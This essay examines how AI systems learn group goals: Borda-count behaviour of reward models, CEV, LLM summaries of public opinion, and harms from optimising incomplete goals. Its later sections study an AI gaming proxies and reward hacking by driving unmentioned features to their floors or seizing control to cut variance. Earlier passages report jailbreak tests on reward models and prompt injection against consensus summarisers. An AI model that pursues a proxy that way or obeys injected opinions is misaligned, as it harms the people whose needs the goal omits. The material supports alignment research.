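The theorem is that standard preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, a long-established voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. In symbols, with N options, the count for option a is

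BC(a) = (1/N) × Σ p(a, b),

where the sum runs over the options b and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which people choose a over b. The learned score of one option is higher than another's exactly when its Borda count is higher.

This happens because training adjusts the scores until, for each option, the total wins they predict against all the others match the actual total, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing too large. An option with more total wins therefore gets a higher score. Who chose it and how much they cared are not part of the calculation. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each option any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes a tendency of working reward models, not their exact scores.

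Suppose the town has money for one of two schemes, a fast trunk line through the centre or a door-to-door minibus service. For 800 residents the trunk line is worth 1.0 and the minibuses 0.9, so they would be happy with either. The other 200 cannot walk to a trunk-line stop, so for them the line is worth 0 and the minibuses 1.0.

| | 800 residents | 200 residents | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk line | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
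| Door-to-door service | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.92 |

If the AI learns from comparisons, it learns from data in which people choose the trunk line 80 per cent of the time. The score gap that predicts this is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of the trunk line. But the minibuses are worth more to residents on average, at 0.92 compared with 0.80 for the trunk line. These averages assume that a value of 1.0 means the same for everyone, which someone could reasonably dispute. An AI that maximises the learned score builds the trunk line, which gives 800 people a tenth of a point more each than the minibuses would and gives the other 200 nothing.

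The score also doesn't show that residents disagreed. The gap would still be 1.39 if all 1,000 residents slightly preferred the trunk line and each chose the minibuses one time in five. The trunk line would then be a good choice. A system that has only the two scores cannot distinguish these cases, so it has no reason to look for the 200.

Collecting more comparisons would not help. If the 800 residents valued the minibuses at 0.2 instead of 0.9, all of them would still choose the trunk line and the data would be identical. But the mean value of the minibuses would be 0.36, and the trunk line would be a much better scheme. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns one score per option from comparisons alone can always rank options by their average value. They also show that the learned order can be wrong even when, for every pair of options, most of the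 answers favour the one with the higher average.

The Borda count has some merit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if disagreement behaves like random noise of the same kind for every option, the learned order generally matches the order of average values. That condition may roughly hold when raters judge which of two summaries reads better. The method goes wrong when an option matters enormously to a particular group, as the Pell Grant and the minibuses do. Even then, playing down extreme preferences has a benefit, because a system that followed the most intense wishes could be dangerous if those wishes were malicious or exaggerated.

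The same paper reports an experiment with real data, in which the hidden context was the instruction given to raters. Raters had compared two possible replies to each conversation, choosing the more helpful and honest reply in half of the conversations and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data. They tested all three with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

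| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Raters who were looking for harm would have rejected nearly all of those answers, but the combined model scored a quarter of them favorably. A developer would see a single score, with no sign that it combined two different standards. The experiment tested reward models, not finished chatbots, but training a chatbot to raise such a score would reward it for giving the harmful answer in such cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score, so that disagreement stays visible.

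### Why it pays to misreport

Under a Borda count with three or more options, people can sometimes get a result they like better by lying about their preferences. Lying can't help when there are only two options, because the only possible lie is a vote for the one they like less.

Suppose a consultant adds a cable car, which everyone in the town ranks last, and residents now prefer the trunk line to the minibuses by only 550 to 450. A scheme gets a point each time a resident ranks it above another. With honest answers, the trunk line gets 1,550 points, the minibuses 1,450 and the cable car none. If the 450 who prefer the minibuses falsely claim to prefer the cable car to the trunk line, the trunk line drops to 1,100 points and the minibuses win with 1,450, even though nobody has changed their answer about the trunk line and the minibuses.

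The 550 on the other side can do the same by ranking the cable car above the minibuses. The trunk line then wins again with 1,100 points, but the cable car comes second with 1,000 and the minibuses last with 900. To the AI, this looks like strong public demand for a cable car. A reward model would rank the three schemes in the same order, because its scores follow the Borda count.

Contractors who rate anonymous chatbot answers for a wage have little reason to answer strategically. Raters have more reason to when they will live with the outcome, as residents will when an AI learns their town's transport goal from them. A campaign group could sway the result just by telling its supporters to choose the cable car whenever it appears beside the trunk line.

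### Arrow's theorem

The cable car example also shows which condition of Arrow's impossibility theorem the Borda count breaks. Arrow considered methods that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He proved that no such method can work for every possible set of rankings, follow any unanimous preference, rank each pair of options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Standard preference learning breaks the condition about pairs, since answers about the cable car determined whether the trunk line or the minibuses ranked higher. Any replacement that uses only rankings must also break at least one condition. The theorem does not imply that all methods are equally bad. It does not apply to a choice between two schemes, where a simple majority vote meets all the conditions. It also does not apply when people's preferences follow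 certain patterns, for instance when everyone has a favourite number of buses per hour and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. Finally, it assumes that the method cannot use information about how strongly people feel. The average values of 0.80 and 0.92 do use that information, which requires comparing one person's feelings with another's.

### Acting only where wishes agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an early answer. He imagined an AI far more capable than any human and argued that it should act only where people's idealised wishes agree, and leave the rest open.

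Yudkowsky calls an idealised wish a *volition*. In simple cases, it is what the person would want if they were better informed. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B. To extrapolate everyone's volition, the AI would predict what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished ...", and had developed further together.

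Such a prediction can be unclear in two ways. *Spread* is unpredictability. For example, the best forecast may be that someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. Yudkowsky also uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

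Wishes are *coherent* when many people's volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. It should be easier to block agreement than to create it, and the AI needs more agreement to steer people towards a specific future than to keep them away from one. Where people's future choices remain unpredictable, it should leave their options open and wait for them to decide. If the whole forecast becomes too chaotic, the AI should stop and call a programmer.

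This deals with much of what goes wrong in L and in the town. Once both groups in L knew what the bridge would do, one of them would stop wanting it, so the agreement would end before the AI acted on it. In the choice of transport scheme, the strong need of 200 residents could outweigh the mild preference of 800. The case of the cynicals and sentimentalists is harder, because they already know the facts. They would still agree about the bridge unless, say, the cynicals came to wish that they objected less to poor people having a voice.

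Yudkowsky had doubts before he finished the essay, which contains the line "This essay is already obsolete!" and withdraws the rules about coherence as a fixed part of the starting design. He reasoned that if changing the programmers' first set of rules required wide agreement, people might never be able to replace a bad set. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that sets out his later position, treats the proposal as far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI. The first such system should do some limited task, and a project might agree in advance to try extrapolated volition with its second.

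In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky describes a danger in giving strong minorities extra weight. One way to give them that weight is to let everyone bargain, with a randomly chosen person deciding everything if talks fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1, failed talks are worth about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99 per cent. They would do better to hand over all the world's resources in return for a promise of no harm. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and accepts it. He adds that humans at their present level of intelligence probably should not try to implement coherent extrapolated volition at all.

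Perhaps the most obvious objection is that very little of what people want may cohere. LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed the idea for years, lists this as one of the idea's two main problems, along with the difficulty of building it. Yudkowsky's original reply was that many disagreements come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which more knowledge and thought would remove. He also suggested that the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who wished everyone well, adds up. Neither point is evidence that values would converge, and he allowed that the AI might find nothing that humanity wants. In that case the attempt should fail visibly, because any answer the AI forced would not reflect what humanity wants.

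Arbital's later, more modest reply is that people may never agree on pizza toppings, but nearly all of them would object to an AI that killed them to make paperclips, so an AI pursuing their common goal could prevent that and leave the toppings alone. If a method found no agreement even on being killed for paperclips, a flaw in the method would be a more likely explanation than real disagreement. But its designers could not safely keep trying new definitions until one gave a sensible answer, because that definition might only be the first whose flaws they could not see.

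This reply probably works for catastrophes, but it leaves the AI with a list of things to prevent and not much of a goal. The town's residents may all want fewer fatal crashes and still have no coherent wish about where the buses should go. Keeping options open isn't neutral in such cases either, because the 200 residents who cannot reach a stop have no service while the AI waits for the town to choose between the trunk line and the minibuses.

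## How faithfully language models summarise what a group wants

A voting rule needs a list of options, but the town's residents answered the survey in their own words. Before anyone can count votes, someone has to condense the 1,000 written answers into a text short enough to act on. Language models do this quickly, and researchers have begun to measure what is lost in their summaries.

### Whose opinions the summary reflects

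*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used ten public questions, such as whether US tariffs would do good or harm and how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, and five language models summarised batches of these opinions. A further 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on several points, including how far it reflected their own perspective. These raters had not written the opinions being summarised, so their ratings could show only whether the summary covered views like theirs.

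To score more summaries than people could read, the researchers trained a small model to predict people's ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with the ratings people gave (1 would be a perfect match), compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model. The small model is still a rough proxy, and the study's main results all depend on it. On its scale from 0 to 1, the 18 language models in the main test averaged between 0.55 and 0.62, or roughly 3.4 to 4.0 on the raters' five-point scale, so the summaries were decent overall.

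The researchers then collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives, and checked whether the summaries reflected minority opinions as well as they reflected the rest. They defined a minority in two ways. The first definition covered people who said their opinion differed from most Americans'. For the second, software grouped the opinions by stance or topic and picked out those whose meaning was furthest from their neighbours'.

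| Definition of a minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People said their own opinion was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Software found the opinion unusual | about 0.03 | about 0.04 |

A gap of 0.04 is about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Randomly drawn groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 or 0.002, so chance does not explain the gap. The groups selected by the two definitions overlap by less than 10 per cent. One person who said they held a minority view had written only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain, which many others also thought. The software selected someone who welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race and who did not know this argument was rare.

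A good summary should produce some gap, since an account of how AI has changed 1,000 lives need not spend much space on the respondent who uses it to brew kombucha. But an average doesn't show whether the loss is harmless or serious. A gap of 0.3 points could mean that every unusual opinion was represented slightly less well, or that nine in ten were represented as well as anyone else's and the tenth scored three points lower. In the town example, that tenth opinion might be the one held by the woman in the sheltered housing.

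Scores rose as the batches grew from 10 opinions to about 100, then levelled off. On this measure, a council should not expect a better summary from 1,000 answers than from 100, but it needs the larger survey to hear about a problem that affects one resident in 500. The order of the opinions made no consistent difference in tests with two models, though the paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings.

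Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI can strengthen democracy, but they acknowledge that minority views are often underrepresented both in models' training data and in the summaries the models write.

### The Habermas Machine

Much of this work follows the design of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The system takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system works in five steps.

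1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate group statements, for instance 32 of them.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings. Several near-identical candidates cannot split the vote under this rule, a protection that the Borda count lacks.
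5. The group members rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner in writing. The system uses their criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way, and the members choose between the old winner and the new one.

The experiments used versions of Chinchilla, a model now long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and a promised bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. They preferred revised statements to first versions in about two-thirds of cases. After deliberation, the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points. It did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

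Outside raters thought the machine captured the majority's view better than the human mediators did, but saw no difference between the two in whether they included the minority's view. In a third of the rounds, participants said afterwards that their own original opinion still expressed their view better than the group's final statement.

The text itself reflected minority opinions fairly well. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average in groups that disagreed, and an analysis of the wording gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one, so giving people a chance to object helped minorities. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this holds only on average, and looks for a voting rule that would guarantee something to every sizeable group. The experiments also cannot show what would happen to a resident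 whose view only one in a hundred shares, because the smallest possible minority in a group of five is one in five.

Step 3 replaces people's votes with predictions of their votes, and the evidence on such predictions is mixed. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used data from 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements on it. An ordinary language model's scores, based only on each person's written opinion, matched their ratings rather weakly, though longer opinions helped. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) had more success with models trained on Brazilians' choices between policies from the 2022 presidential election. These models predicted a person's other choices better than assuming that everyone backs whatever their own side's candidate proposes. Tessler and colleagues likewise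 found that their specially trained predictor beat a much larger general-purpose model. A council that skips this training and asks a chatbot what each resident would vote for is likely to get worse predictions.

A later system, *Habermolt* (2026), delegates more of the process. Each user has an AI agent that writes candidate statements and ranks everyone's candidates, and a Schulze vote picks the current winner. Users can edit or withdraw what their agent has written, which triggers a new count, but those who never check are represented only by their agent's guesses.

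### Whether a popular statement shows agreement

Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that a high ranking is poor evidence of shared understanding. The Habermas Machine's results show that a model can find wording that people rate highly. The members may have weighed one another's reasons, or they may just have come across a phrase that suited everybody. Flechtner calls the result "underdetermined" rather than wrong, because the rankings fit both explanations.

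A measure from political science, the Deliberative Reason Index, could help to decide between them. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations, such as noise or cost, and rank a list of policies. For every pair of people, the researcher calculates one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings, and takes the gap between the two. The index is then

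DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap over all pairs).

If two residents' ratings of considerations correlate at 0.8 but their rankings of transport schemes correlate at only 0.3, the gap is 0.5, and a group made up of such pairs scores 0 on the index. A group scores 1 when its members differ over policies exactly as much as they differ over considerations. Members of that group can still disagree about what to do, so the index measures shared reasoning rather than agreement.

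In Flechtner's own experiments, groups of five AI agents discussed topics from 12 citizens' assemblies. With detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the agents raised their index by about 0.03, compared with about 0.10 for the human assemblies, and their initial views were about a third as diverse as the humans'. This is more of a concern for systems like *Habermolt* than for the Habermas Machine, which works from opinions that people wrote, so the result is not direct evidence against it. *Habermolt* users' own opinions may still supply the diversity that Flechtner's agents lacked.

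*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related objection from Volpe. Volpe points out that Habermas did not argue for steering deliberation towards consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against the kind of discussion Habermas had in mind.

Two results from the original experiments suggest that people responded to the content of the statements and not just to pleasant wording. Groups preferred revised statements that took members' criticisms into account over statements that ignored those criticisms. People who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the positions that others in their group had started from. Neither result shows that members came to share reasons, because people can converge on a position for conflicting reasons.

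Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, also make a modest claim for the statement itself. By common ground they mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. The machine's output is a proposal that people can criticise, approve or reject, not a binding policy. This largely answers Flechtner, because high rankings are reasonable evidence of a good draft. But it does not justify an AI adopting the winning statement as its goal, because the AI would then be treating a draft meant for discussion as a final decision.

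With much larger groups, they write, optimising for endorsement may lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance", and nobody can easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions contains invented ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. Residents could inspect the text at every stage. However, if 100 residents need step-free access and one sits at each table, the table statements may leave it out because only one person in ten raised it. The later rounds would then include no record that a tenth of the residents need it.

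Once a summary has consequences, some people will try to manipulate the model that writes it. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis uses data from a 2023 British experiment to study *prompt injection*, in this case an opinion written to make the model favour one view or suppress another. Its success depends on the balance of opinions and the attacker's rhetoric. The proposed defence combines a detector, a structured version of each opinion, and reinforcement learning. This training needs a standard for a correct consensus, for which the thesis defines a majority rule. If the model is rewarded for stating the majority's view, it may learn to discount sincere minority opinions along with attacks, since both pull the statement away from what most people wrote.

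### From thousands of votes to a list of principles

AI companies have also condensed public input into rules for their models. The exercise that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project is unusually well documented. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) lists the choices that staff made. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Staff supplied 21 example statements to start with. They then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules they thought the training method could not implement, such as one requiring the AI to report illegal activity. This left 275 of the 1,127 statements that participants had submitted.

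Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. Staff then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, which favours statements that both groups like. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74. The larger group was nearly twice the size of the smaller, so a statement with 95 per cent support in the larger group and 70 per cent in the smaller has about the same overall support, but it scores only about 0.67.

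The list had no natural cut-off, so staff worked down it until they had 95 separate ideas. They chose that number because it matched Anthropic's existing constitution, and they thought training was more likely to succeed with a document of similar length. This put the threshold at about 0.72, so the first statement passes and the second fails. Staff then merged similar statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". Anthropic (2023) reports that this produced 75 principles. Participants had voted only on the original statements. Huang and colleagues left the model to decide which principle should take priority when two conflict.

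*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly addresses this, but it protects only groups that can be identified from voting patterns. Blind people, for example, would get no protection if they were spread evenly across the two voting groups. A majority can still look after a minority's needs if it happens to think of them, and the public's constitution did ask the model to be accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own version did not emphasise. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the comparison model on all nine social dimensions tested, with no measurable loss in mathematics or language understanding.

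*C3AI* (2025) later gathered principles from many sources but left out the finished constitution, on the grounds that researchers had created it by modifying the public's statements. It instead used the 20 original statements that drew the most agreement and the 20 that drew the most disagreement.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which staff had even more control. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt staff had picked. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the company's specification and agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time, though a different model might have applied the specification differently. Where they disagreed, a researcher or a model proposed changes to the specification. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

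One reason for such a review is that someone judging a single conversation cannot see that a permissive rule would allow political manipulation on a massive scale. But the review also means that the company made the decisions, using evidence from the public. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the participants, and that the participants judged each behaviour without weighing one principle against another.

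### Three errors of summary

A summary can be unfaithful by leaving out a view, by blending views into one that nobody holds, or by being so general that everyone can agree with it.

Suppose 15 of the town's 1,000 residents ask for quiet streets, and the AI writes, "Residents want faster journeys and buses that run on time." The sentence is true of most residents but leaves out what the 15 asked for. A round of criticism helps because those 15 would notice the omission at once if they saw the draft. If the council only asked residents to rate the sentence, nearly all the others would rate it highly, and the council would probably publish it.

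Blending is harder to detect. If half a town wants the high street closed to cars and the other half wants it open all day, an AI might write that residents want it closed to cars in the afternoons, which nobody asked for. This may be a sensible compromise, and if residents read it and vote for it, the council can fairly say that they accept it. But the AI was wrong to report it as something they already wanted. Measuring where the statement falls between the two sides would not reveal the error, because an afternoon closure falls within the range of residents' opinions. In the Habermas Machine experiments, 96 per cent of group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions.

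Asking for approval tends to reward the third error. For this reason, *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for teaching people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality separately from its support. According to its scoring guide, "the wage should be fair" may win wide support but score low on quality, while a proposal with a concrete mechanism may do the reverse. In the town, the equivalent would be "Residents want a high street that works for everyone." All 1,000 residents could sign that, including both sides of the argument about cars, and an AI that took it as a goal would still have to decide whether to allow cars.

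## What happens to the things a goal leaves out

"Faster, more reliable journeys" is specific enough to act on, but it does not mention quiet streets or access for people who do not drive. An AI could pursue this goal without harming either, for example by speeding up the buses and leaving the quiet street as it was. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a model and proved when this happens within it.

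### A model with limited resources

The model represents the world as a list of features, each with a number, where higher is better. In the town these might be speed, reliability, quiet and access. True value goes up whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. The features share limited resources. Raising any feature uses more of them, and states that would need more than a fixed limit are impossible. Each feature also has a floor below which it cannot fall.

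The AI receives a goal whose score rises with the features included in it and doesn't depend on any others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's only assumption about how the AI works is that it keeps changing the world, moving only through possible states, until its score is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its floor there. Suppose the AI has settled on a state in which quiet is still above its floor. It could make the town slightly noisier without lowering its score, because the score does not count quiet. This would free some resources, such as road space on a residential street, which the AI could use to make journeys a little faster and raise its score. So this state was not the best available, and the AI would not have settled there. The same reasoning applies to access and to anything else the goal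 omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad, depending on how low the floors are and how much people care about the omitted features. Their model covers only goals that leave something out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a goal that names every feature can still end badly if it weights them wrongly.

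### The town in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four features, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. In the simulation, true value rises, levels off and then drops below where it started. The drop occurs whichever two features the designers choose.

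The same arithmetic applies to the town, where true value is the sum of speed, reliability, quiet and access. None of the four can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100 units of resources. The summary goal counts only speed and reliability. Because of the squares, each improvement uses more resources than the one before. Raising speed from 4 to 5 uses 9 units, and raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. The town starts with speed and reliability at 4 and quiet and access at 5, which uses 82 units and leaves 18 to spare.

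| | Speed and reliability (each) | Quiet and access (each) | Summary score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Nothing left to spare | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Back to the starting value | 6.68 | 2.32 | 13.4 | 18 |
| Near the end | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible summary score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the AI uses the spare resources, and both its summary score and the town's true value rise until the town reaches its best possible state, with every feature at 5. After that, the AI can improve speed or reliability only by reducing quiet or access. The trade-off is almost even initially and gets steadily worse. By the time the town's true value has fallen back to its starting level, the AI has made 87 per cent of its total gain in summary score. The final step, from 14 to 14.1, lowers true value by nearly two points.

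A council that reviewed the project during the first stretch would correctly conclude that it was working. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a general result of this kind, called "Goldilocks' Law", which states that however little information designers convey about what they want, some imperfect goal will improve on the present state of things, provided the AI that pursues it is limited enough. But good early results are poor evidence about what comes next, because between 8 and 10 on the summary score, this town looks exactly like one where the summary left out nothing that mattered.

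The good first stretch is not guaranteed either. The table assumes that the AI leaves quiet and access alone until it has to cut them, but other routes are possible in the model. The AI could begin by removing all the quiet in the town to raise speed from 4 to 4.1. Its score would rise by 0.1, while true value would fall from 18 to 13.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out such moves only when they add the assumption that the AI is "efficient", meaning it gives up no more of the other features than its gains require.

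### How large the loss can get

Quiet and access cannot fall below 0 in the town, which limits the damage. An example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), is better for seeing what happens when the floors are lower. (The town's rule about squares would not work for this, because a quiet of −10 would use as many resources as a quiet of 10.) Neth, a philosopher, imagines a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, and the resource limit is

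2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best state has happiness and beauty both at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. If an AI maximises happiness alone and beauty cannot fall below 0, happiness and true value are both about 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only to 4.32, and true value drops to about −5.7. If beauty can fall to −100, happiness is still 4.32 but true value is about −95.7, so compared with the case where beauty stops at 0, the AI has given up 100 points of beauty for 0.07 points of happiness.

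Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies when losses can grow without limit like this. For every level of true value, it requires the set of states that are worth at least that much and that the resource limit allows, ignoring the floors, to be *compact*. Here that means the set includes its own boundary and does not go on forever in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

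If the condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete goal is guaranteed to bring true value down to any given level, however terrible, or lower, provided that any one of the features the goal omits can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, with some technical assumptions, the condition holds when each feature adds less and less value for the resources it uses as it grows, as many good things do.

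Neth accepts the proof but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for predicting harm. One objection is that the theorem only covers what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. If the floor is 0 in the example with happiness and beauty, the AI lowers the true value from 6 to 4.25 in a world that starts with both features at 3, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 in a world that starts with both at 2. The compactness condition holds in both cases.

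Floors make as much difference in the town. Suppose the law already limits noise and protects bus stops, so quiet and access cannot fall below 3. The AI then finishes with speed and reliability at about 6.4 each and a true value of 18.8, up from 18 at the start. The goal still leaves out quiet and access, but the floors limit the harm the AI can do by pursuing it.

The other objection is that compactness excludes any scale of value that has a lowest point. If the lowest possible value is 0, the set of states worth at least 0 includes every possible state, and without the floors that set is unbounded. Yet an AI can still do a lot of harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1 but ranks every state exactly as before. The AI ends up in the same state, and people rank that state just as low among the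 alternatives, but the theorem no longer applies. There are good reasons to want such a limit, since values without limits cause problems in decisions under uncertainty.

Both objections seem right to me in substance, but the one about floors has more practical weight.

Nobody can tell how much harm an incomplete goal will do without knowing how far each feature it omits can fall.

### When the end is worse than the start

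Neth proposes two conditions that depend on the actual floors and not on hypothetical ones.

- *Minimal Balance*: in every possible state where true value is at its highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature is above its floor now, and every possible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the present one.

The town meets both conditions. Its best state has all four features at 5, so quiet and access are well above their floors. Quiet, which starts at 5, illustrates Actual Balance. If quiet were 0, the town would do best by sharing its resources evenly among the other three features. Each would reach about 5.77, for a total of 17.3, which is less than the town's current 18.

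With Actual Balance, the case against pursuing an incomplete goal to the end is short.

1. If an AI optimises the goal fully and settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its floor in that state.
2. At least one of those features is above its floor now, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present.
3. Therefore the AI leaves people worse off than they are now.

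The first premise is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, so it holds wherever their model fits. The second is a factual claim about a particular place, which Neth supports by suggesting that the world is already somewhat balanced, often for good reasons. In his example, a university department that counts publications might do well to publish more papers that are each a little less significant, but no number of papers would make up for a total lack of significance. The claim is just as plausible for a town where nobody could sleep if all quiet were lost.

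It is less plausible for a place that is already doing badly. If all four features started at 3, the town's true value would be 12, and the AI's final state, at 14.1, would be better even with no quiet and no access. The woman in the sheltered housing might disagree, but in this calculation faster journeys for others make up for her loss.

The second premise is also stronger than the conclusion needs. It would be enough for the present to be better than every possible state in which all the unmentioned features are at their floors. When all four features are at 4, the town's true value is 16, and Actual Balance fails because a town with no quiet could reach 17.3. The AI still makes things worse, because it removes access as well as quiet and finishes at 14.1.

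Neither of Neth's conditions requires an exact scale of value. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are worse than the present. This is useful because true wants may not have numerical values. Residents do not have to agree that quiet is worth 5, as long as a town without quiet would be worse than the one they have. But Neth sets aside the problem of combining different people's values, so if residents disagree about that comparison, his conditions do not determine whose view counts.

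Neth also defines two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest possible true value minus the true value the AI ends with. In the town, this is 20 − 14.1, or 5.9. *Actual proxy loss* is the present true value minus the value at the end, or 3.9. The ideal loss is the most it would be worth paying to find and pursue what people really want, so the council should pay for a much fuller consultation if it could achieve that at a cost equivalent to 2 points. A positive actual loss means the town would have done better to leave things alone. With the legal floors of 3, the ideal loss is still 1.2, but the actual loss is −0.8, so the AI helps the town, though a better goal would help it more.

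Both measures depend only on the end state, and the theorem does not establish how soon an AI will reach it. The town could spend years near its best state before the decline, and the council might change the goal or halt the AI in that time. Neth acknowledges that predicting the short run would require stronger assumptions about how the AI searches.

### When leaving something out does no harm

The proof works only if every omitted feature uses resources that the AI could use for its goal instead, and some features don't. If red and green buses cost the same, changing the colour frees nothing, so an AI that ignores colour has no reason to change it. Other features use resources that would do more good elsewhere. In another of Neth's examples, x and y can total at most 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the goal mentions only y. A unit of y takes up as much of that total as a unit of x but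 is worth twice as much, so people would want the AI to give up x for y anyway.

Spare resources also protect what a goal omits, but only while they last. An AI that maximises its score will go on to cut quiet and access once it has used up the slack. A modest target might avoid this. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that should produce 15 widgets instead of as many as possible, and might therefore just do its job. The difficulty is that output varies by chance. If the AI loses (v − 15)² points when it makes v widgets, its expected score is

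−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

Once the average is right, the AI can still gain by making output more predictable, and reducing the variance to almost zero could take an unusual amount of control over its surroundings. An AI told to keep the average journey at 15 minutes might likewise close the Saturday market, because nobody can predict how many people it will bring.

An AI may also have learned some concern for things its goal does not mention. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI that responds partly to its evaluation and partly to what its designers actually want. This AI puts too little effort into features that nobody evaluates, but it does not necessarily abandon them. In the town, an AI that gave quiet and access half the weight of speed and reliability would finish at a true value of about 19, better than the start.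 If that weight were zero, it would drive every omitted feature to its floor.

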